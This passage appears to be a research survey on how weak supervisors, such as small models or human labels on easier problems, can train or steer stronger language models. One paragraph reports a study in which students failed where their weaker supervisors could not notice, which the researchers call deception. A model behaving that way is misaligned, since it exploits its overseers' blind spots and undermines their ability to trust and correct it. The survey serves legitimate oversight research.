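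Only two of the four datasets involved written reasoning. One of these, StrategyQA, has yes-or-no answers, so GSM8K was the only test in which the model had to produce its own answer. When the model was fine-tuned instead of prompted, easy-to-hard transfer was worse on GSM8K than on the other datasets, although training on easy problems worked as well as training on hard ones across GSM8K problems of all levels.

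Easy data can even be the better choice when hard labels are unreliable. In a simulation on science questions, Hase and colleagues mislabeled hard examples at twice the rate of easy ones. Training on easy examples gave better results on hard questions than training on hard ones once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

Ten school-level questions cannot teach a model college science. Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, so this is another case of elicitation. Their results therefore provide little evidence about skills a model would have to learn.

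### Why other studies find weak transfer

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They defined difficulty by how language models perform, using published results from more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets. Their statistical model comes from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

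Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when the two are equal, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. The team sorted each dataset into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Models improved most on the groups closest in difficulty to the one they were trained on. The gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes a model did worse than before training.

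Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of difficulty. Human measures of difficulty corresponded only weakly to difficulty for models. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on GSM8K and −0.08 on MATH. A set of problems that people find easy will therefore include some that are hard for models, which makes transfer look better than it is. Burns and colleagues raised a similar doubt about their preliminary tests, in which GPT-4 estimated how hard each question was. Training on the easiest 30% generalized very well, but noise in the estimates may have made the result look better than it was. For supervision, though, the human definition is what matters, because it determines which problems people can label correctly. Developers benefit if some of those problems are hard for models.

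The baselines differ too. Kordi and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, when it had already learned to follow instructions. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on any group produced almost no gain on any other. There may have been little left to elicit, in which case the result is compatible with the finding that easy and hard examples work equally well. The experiments also didn't test evaluators, so they provide little evidence for or against the proposal of Sun and colleagues.

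The size of the jump matters under either definition. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct moves for chess puzzles rated below a cut-off, which they varied from 800 to 1300. The ratings reflected how human players had fared on the puzzles. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, but above 2000 they did no better than without training, and sometimes slightly worse. Hase and colleagues found a gentler decline on college science questions, where SGR fell from 74% with eighth-grade examples to 57% with third-grade ones.

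The size of the jump in difficulty from training to test problems may also explain why two studies of reinforcement learning conflict. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports that small models trained on levels 1 to 3 of MATH did about as well as models trained on all five levels, and better on level 4, which is only one level above the hardest problems they trained on. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that models trained on easier problems failed to generalize to harder ones, but it trained each model on a single level, so the gap could be as large as four levels.

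The hardest problems are those a model never solves. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) explains why reinforcement learning stalls on them. The usual algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem, so when every attempt fails, the model learns nothing. Mixing in easier problems produced quick early gains, but performance then levelled off lower than when the model trained on the hard problems alone. Training kept improving the model on problems it could already solve. Showing the model the opening of a correct solution did help, but that requires someone who can solve the problem.

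Agents trained on easy tasks improve on harder ones. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that coding agents trained on easy tasks gained 4.8 percentage points on medium tasks and 3.6 on hard ones. Hard training tasks may still be better when they can be scored reliably. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that in AlfWorld, a simulated household, a small model trained on hard tasks beat one trained on easy tasks by 8.7 points.

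Finally, models handle a longer version of a familiar procedure better than an unfamiliar combination of skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model could already solve two kinds of algebra problem separately. Reinforcement learning taught it to solve chains of three to five such problems only if its earlier training had included chains of two. However, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that models trained on arithmetic puzzles could also solve puzzles with unseen structures. If models do need small examples of each combination, supervisors must know in advance which combinations the hard tasks will involve.

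### Tasks that differ in kind

MATH problems have definite answers at every level from 1 to 5, but the most important work of a superhuman system may not. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) focuses on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its main example is deciding whether a body of research shows that a new AI system is safe.

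A developer could train a model on a related task that people can check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it learns to design a test that reveals dishonesty. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model learns only to predict the results of bad tests. Nobody could measure whether the skill had transferred, because that would require judging the new test's quality.

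Some evidence suggests that training transfers less well to problems that differ in kind than to problems that differ in degree. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that most training methods transferred from short procedures to longer ones, but that transfer was close to zero or negative when the same procedure appeared in a different representation.

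Canavan and colleagues found that training on easy problems sometimes works even when the hard task is less similar. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on statements about which of two numbers is larger. With a 70B model, the probe ranked safe computer commands above malicious ones 87% of the time. No method that learned from the commands themselves exceeded 75% when at least 99% of its training examples were safe. With an 8B model, though, the probe ranked the commands correctly only 67% of the time. The probe was also about as confident on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics.

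One reply to the objection is that models already write well, even though writing has no clear criteria. Bowkis and colleagues respond that people judge writing well, so developers can reward good writing directly. A better reply is that people may be able to judge parts of a task even when they can't judge the whole. They could divide the task into smaller questions, judge those, and use the results to check whether a model trained on easier work has learned the right skill. Researchers can try this now on tasks that only experts can judge, or on research questions answered only after the model's training data ended.

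The argument for step-by-step evaluators is weaker outside mathematics, where this reply applies it. A line of algebra is right or wrong, but people have to judge how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Ten experiments may also share one mistaken assumption, so people who assess each one sensibly can still be too confident in the combined result. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often the parts of such tasks are easier to judge than the whole.

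## Can weak preferences, critiques and steering improve open-ended answers?

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so developers rely on people to compare two replies and pick the better one. Weak-to-strong experiments use such comparisons for three tasks: choosing the better of two finished replies, training a model to write better replies, and steering a model while it writes. Choosing is the easiest to measure, but good results on it do not guarantee better writing. A judge can be accurate on replies that other models wrote and still reward a bad reply that a model has learned to produce because it scores well.

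### Choosing the better of two replies

A reward model predicts which reply people would prefer, and developers train a chatbot to score highly on it. Burns and colleagues trained reward models on ChatGPT's comparison data, replacing people's choices with a smaller model's guesses. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was usually about 10% and almost never passed 20%, even when the supervisor and student were fairly close in size.

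When the supervisor was much smaller, the student's accuracy rose early in training and then fell, well before it had seen every example once. The student was therefore learning the supervisor's patterns of error rather than memorising particular examples. Stopping training when accuracy peaked, which again required ground truth, added about 5 percentage points to PGR.

A preliminary round of training helped more. The team first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and both good and bad replies, without telling it which replies people had preferred. This was meant to make the qualities of a reply more prominent in the model before it saw any weak labels. This training raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model received it too. Combining it with ideal stopping, which depends on ground truth, gave the best PGR, 30–40%. Some of the replies may also have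 come from people or stronger models, which would have shown the student better writing than its supervisor could produce.

Burns and colleagues did not go on to train a chatbot against these reward models, so their results concern judging alone.

The Claude agents in Anthropic's April 2026 experiment made far more progress on the same kind of task, with a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences. Wen and colleagues used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. They also tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and code, but all three testbeds were two-way classification. The student picked the better of two chat replies, or classified a mathematical solution or a program as correct or incorrect, but did not generate any of these itself.

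Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code in these transfers. The code score was about double what the researchers' own methods had achieved. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgements, which were much less accurate for programs.

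A similar dependence may explain why the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 brought no clear gain. The method in that trial had scored 0.78 on the small models. It treats each weak label as evidence to weigh against the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the weak model prefers reply B, and it picks the right reply 60% of the time. If the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, the combined probability for A is

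(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

and the method overrules the weak label. If the strong model gives A only a 52% chance, the same calculation yields 0.42 and the weak label stands. On Anthropic's production data, the strong model's preferences were too faint to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences badly, since they only had the model answer "A" or "B" in a single token. Letting it reason first might produce clearer opinions. Until someone tries this, the near-perfect PGR applies to small models whose opinions were easy to draw out.

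### Training a model to write what a weak judge prefers

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used a weak model's preferences to train larger models to write replies. The weak model, OPT-125M, has 125 million parameters. It learned from human comparisons of chatbot replies, then labeled new pairs. Tao and Li trained the larger models on these labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the preferred reply in each pair and less likely to write the other. They compared the results with identical models trained on human labels for the same pairs.

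Students trained on weak labels wrote about as well as those trained on human labels. GPT-4 compared their replies to 100 prompts, and each of the five weakly supervised students it judged won close to 50% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Human labels set the ceiling in this experiment, so a tie means that the student recovered nearly all of the performance that human labels give. A large reward model, used as a substitute for human opinion, rated the weakly supervised students as high or higher. The result also held for summaries of Reddit posts.

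This seems to contradict the 10% PGR reported in 2023. Tao and Li attribute the difference to the earlier measure, accuracy at predicting people's choices, which they argue are too noisy to serve as a standard. OPT-125M agreed with people on only 60.6% of pairs, but where they disagreed, the large reward model agreed with OPT-125M 44.3% of the time. Many of these pairs were close calls. When GPT-4 judged each pair ten times, it was less consistent on pairs where OPT-125M and people disagreed than on pairs where they agreed.

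Another of their experiments suggests that the labels mattered less than the rest of the training procedure. The table shows the large reward model's average score for a student with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Weak labels used for training | Score | Gain over the untrained student |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.84 | 2.61 |
| Only those that agreed with people | 4.78 | 2.56 |
| Only those that contradicted people | 4.01 | 1.79 |

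Labels that always contradicted human preferences still produced more than two thirds of the gain. Before this training, the student had only learned to predict text, and every version of the training began by having it imitate the chosen replies. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to write like a chatbot. That would also explain why labels from a small supervisor, OPT-125M, worked about as well as labels from a model 64 times larger. Starting with a student that already behaves like a chatbot would better test what weak preferences add.

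Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, did include such a student. They dispense with weak labels and instead compare a small model before and after its own preference training. The large model then learns to change in the same way. For a reply y to a request x, training reduces the square of

γ · log[strong_new(y | x) / strong_old(y | x)] − log[weak_after(y | x) / weak_before(y | x)]

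averaged over the length of the reply. If preference training made the small model twice as likely to write y, then with γ at 0.5 the large model should become four times as likely to write it. A small γ thus amplifies the change, so the large model can go further than the small one did.

With this method, Qwen2-7B-Instruct raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 39.7% to 49.6%. On AlpacaEval 2, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 47.0%, a measure that corrects for judges' preference for long replies. Language models judge the answers in both benchmarks. In a separate test on everyday dialogue, judged by GPT-4o-mini, the method beat DPO applied directly to the large model, although the authors had found DPO hard to tune.

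Zhu and colleagues also ran a toy experiment in which the only goal was to write summaries of 20 to 30 tokens. The large model learned this from the small one about as well as it did through its own reinforcement learning. Its summary lengths were distributed differently from the small model's, so it was not simply copying. But length is purely a matter of style, so the experiment shows how readily the method transmits style.

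These win rates would not reveal a student that satisfies its weak judge but fails on cases the judge doesn't understand. *Super(ficial)-alignment* tests for this directly, in both reward modelling and preference training. The researchers trained students to be harmless while a second goal, such as helpfulness, conflicted with this. Some of the resulting failures occurred on cases that the student understood and its supervisor did not, and the share of such failures grew as the gap between the models widened. Passing the supervision through a medium-sized model helped only somewhat. The researchers call this deception, but they measured where the failures occurred, not whether the student failed there deliberately. The effect is troubling either way, because these are the failures the supervisor is least able to notice.

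### Steering with the difference between two small models

A small model can also influence a large one without training it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, leave the large model unchanged and use two small models to choose among its possible continuations. One small model has had preference training and the other is the same model beforehand. The score of a piece of text y is

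log p_tuned(y | x) − log p_untuned(y | x)

Suppose the large model proposes two ways to continue a reply. The tuned small model gives the first a probability of 0.02 and the untuned one gives it 0.01, for a score of log 0.02 − log 0.01 ≈ 0.69. For the second, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.06, and the score is about −0.69. The search keeps the first continuation, even though the tuned small model would be more likely to write the second. Subtracting the untuned model's log probability accounts for how likely each continuation was before preference training, so the score measures how much the training changed that likelihood.

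The search repeats this choice every few words. In the summarization experiments, the large model extended each of four partial summaries in four ways, adding five tokens each time. The search kept the best four of the 16 results and repeated the process until the summaries were complete. All the text comes from the large model, so the method works even on a commercial model whose internal probabilities are hidden.

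On AlpacaEval 2, two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model steered much stronger models. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 34.4% to 37.9%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's rose from 16.0% to 20.1%. The small models' own win rates were about 10%. GPT-4 Turbo was both the opponent and the judge, so these results depend on a single model's judgments.

Two comparisons help explain the gain. Searching with the large model's own probabilities brought no obvious improvement, so the small models contributed something. Using the small models' score only to choose among finished replies brought little improvement, so much of the benefit came from discarding poor continuations early. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the method would help on problems with correct answers or only adapts a model's existing knowledge and skills to people's preferences.

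### Weak models as critics

A person who can't solve a problem may still notice that an answer ignores one of the problem's conditions. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the weak model to critique answers instead of labeling or ranking them. The strong model writes a draft, the weak model critiques it, and the strong model revises it. The weak model doesn't have to be able to produce the right answer, as long as its comments don't mislead the strong model.

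With a 3.8-billion-parameter critic and a 14-billion-parameter writer, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests instruction following. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 50.5% to 52.0%, or about three more correct answers. A second pair of models, which reason at length before answering, went from 71.7% to 75.0% on 60 competition mathematics problems, solving two more.

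The large gain on IFEval may come more from revising than from the critic. The strong model wrote its answer twice in these runs but once in the baseline, and Jin and colleagues did not report how well it revises without a critique. They did test deliberately bad critiques, and where possible they chose ones that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts was correct, in percent.

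| Method | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 74.8 | 72.3 |
| Revision after the weak model's critiques | 77.3 | 84.6 |
| Revision after one of its worst critiques | 68.2 | 81.6 |

Bad critiques hurt the strong model's performance on science questions. On IFEval, the model still improved substantially after bad critiques, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from rereading its own answer. IFEval's instructions, such as a required format or word count, can also be checked by a program, and a model can often spot mistakes of this kind by rereading.

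Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to write as though it had already received a useful critique. Its average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval. On held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The team counted a critique as useful only if it led to a correct revised answer and passed a relevance check. The training therefore depends on ground truth, as most of the reasoning experiments did. Revising answers at the time of use needs no ground truth, so a supervisor could apply that part of the proposal to work nobody can grade.

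### Reusing what a small model learned

The difference between two small models can transfer more than preferences to a larger model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* applies this difference to mathematics. It rewards a larger student for writing what reinforcement learning had made a 1.5-billion-parameter model more likely to write, with a penalty that keeps the student close to its starting point.

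The table shows accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, in percent.

| Model and training | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, reinforcement learning | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reusing the small model's change | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B, reusing the small model's change | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
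| Qwen3-4B, reusing the small model's change | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

The two larger students were already better than the trained small model and still improved. When R1-Distill-7B learned to imitate the small model outright, its score on AIME 2024 fell from 56.7% to about 50%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a 5-point difference is one or two problems, but the gains appeared with every student in both years. Once the small model was trained, the transfer took about four hours on eight processors, whereas the same researchers reported about 320 hours for reinforcement learning on the 7B model.

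The reward becomes unreliable if the student is trained too far towards it. Training on the first 2,000 tokens of each solution worked better than training on the first 6,000, although using 6,000 moved the student further in the direction the reward encouraged. The authors think this is probably because, late in a long solution, the student writes things that neither small model would have written. Both small models then assign that text tiny probabilities, and the ratio between them can be large without meaning anything. The best penalty strength also differed between model pairs. The team could compare settings because AIME has known answers. A supervisor without an answer key would see the reward rise but could not tell whether the work was improving.

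### Ability, preferences or only style

The preference experiments can't separate better answers from better-presented ones, because language models judged each reply as a whole. Correcting for length still leaves superficial advantages from tone, layout and confidence. Zhou and colleagues found that changing single words, such as "hate" to "love", was probably enough to make film reviews more positive, while summaries needed changes to longer passages. The summary result suggests that more than word choice changed, but not necessarily that accuracy improved.

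Better style alone cannot make a wrong answer to a mathematics problem right. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) added the difference between two small models' predictions to a large model's predictions, then trained the large model towards the result. The large model, Qwen3-8B, improved from an average of 17.0% to 51.8% across four sets of competition problems. The small model that supplied the improvement scored 48.8%, and training Qwen3-8B to imitate it directly gave 46.5%. The method also helped without reinforcement learning. Using the difference between two ordinary models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, raised the average to 23.0%, even though both were weaker than Qwen3-8B.

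Most of the larger gain probably came from an ability that Qwen3-8B already had, which the small models seem to have taught it to use. Yu and colleagues ran the model with its long reasoning switched off, and after training it averaged 64.5% on AIME 2024 and 2025. Jin and colleagues ran the same model with reasoning switched on and no extra training, and it scored 71.7% on those problems.

The tokens favoured most by the difference fit this reading. Yu and colleagues sorted the steps of 200 solutions by function and looked at the 1% of tokens that reinforcement learning had strengthened most. Planning accounted for 15.7% of these, compared with 8.6% of all tokens, while calculation accounted for 24.0%, compared with 40.7% of all tokens. Part of what the small model transfers to the large one is therefore a way of organising the work, which goes beyond style but does not amount to new knowledge.

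The habit helped on some tasks outside mathematics. After Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics alone, its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 38.9% to 56.5%, but its score on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows unfamiliar instructions, rose only from 26.3% to 27.0%.
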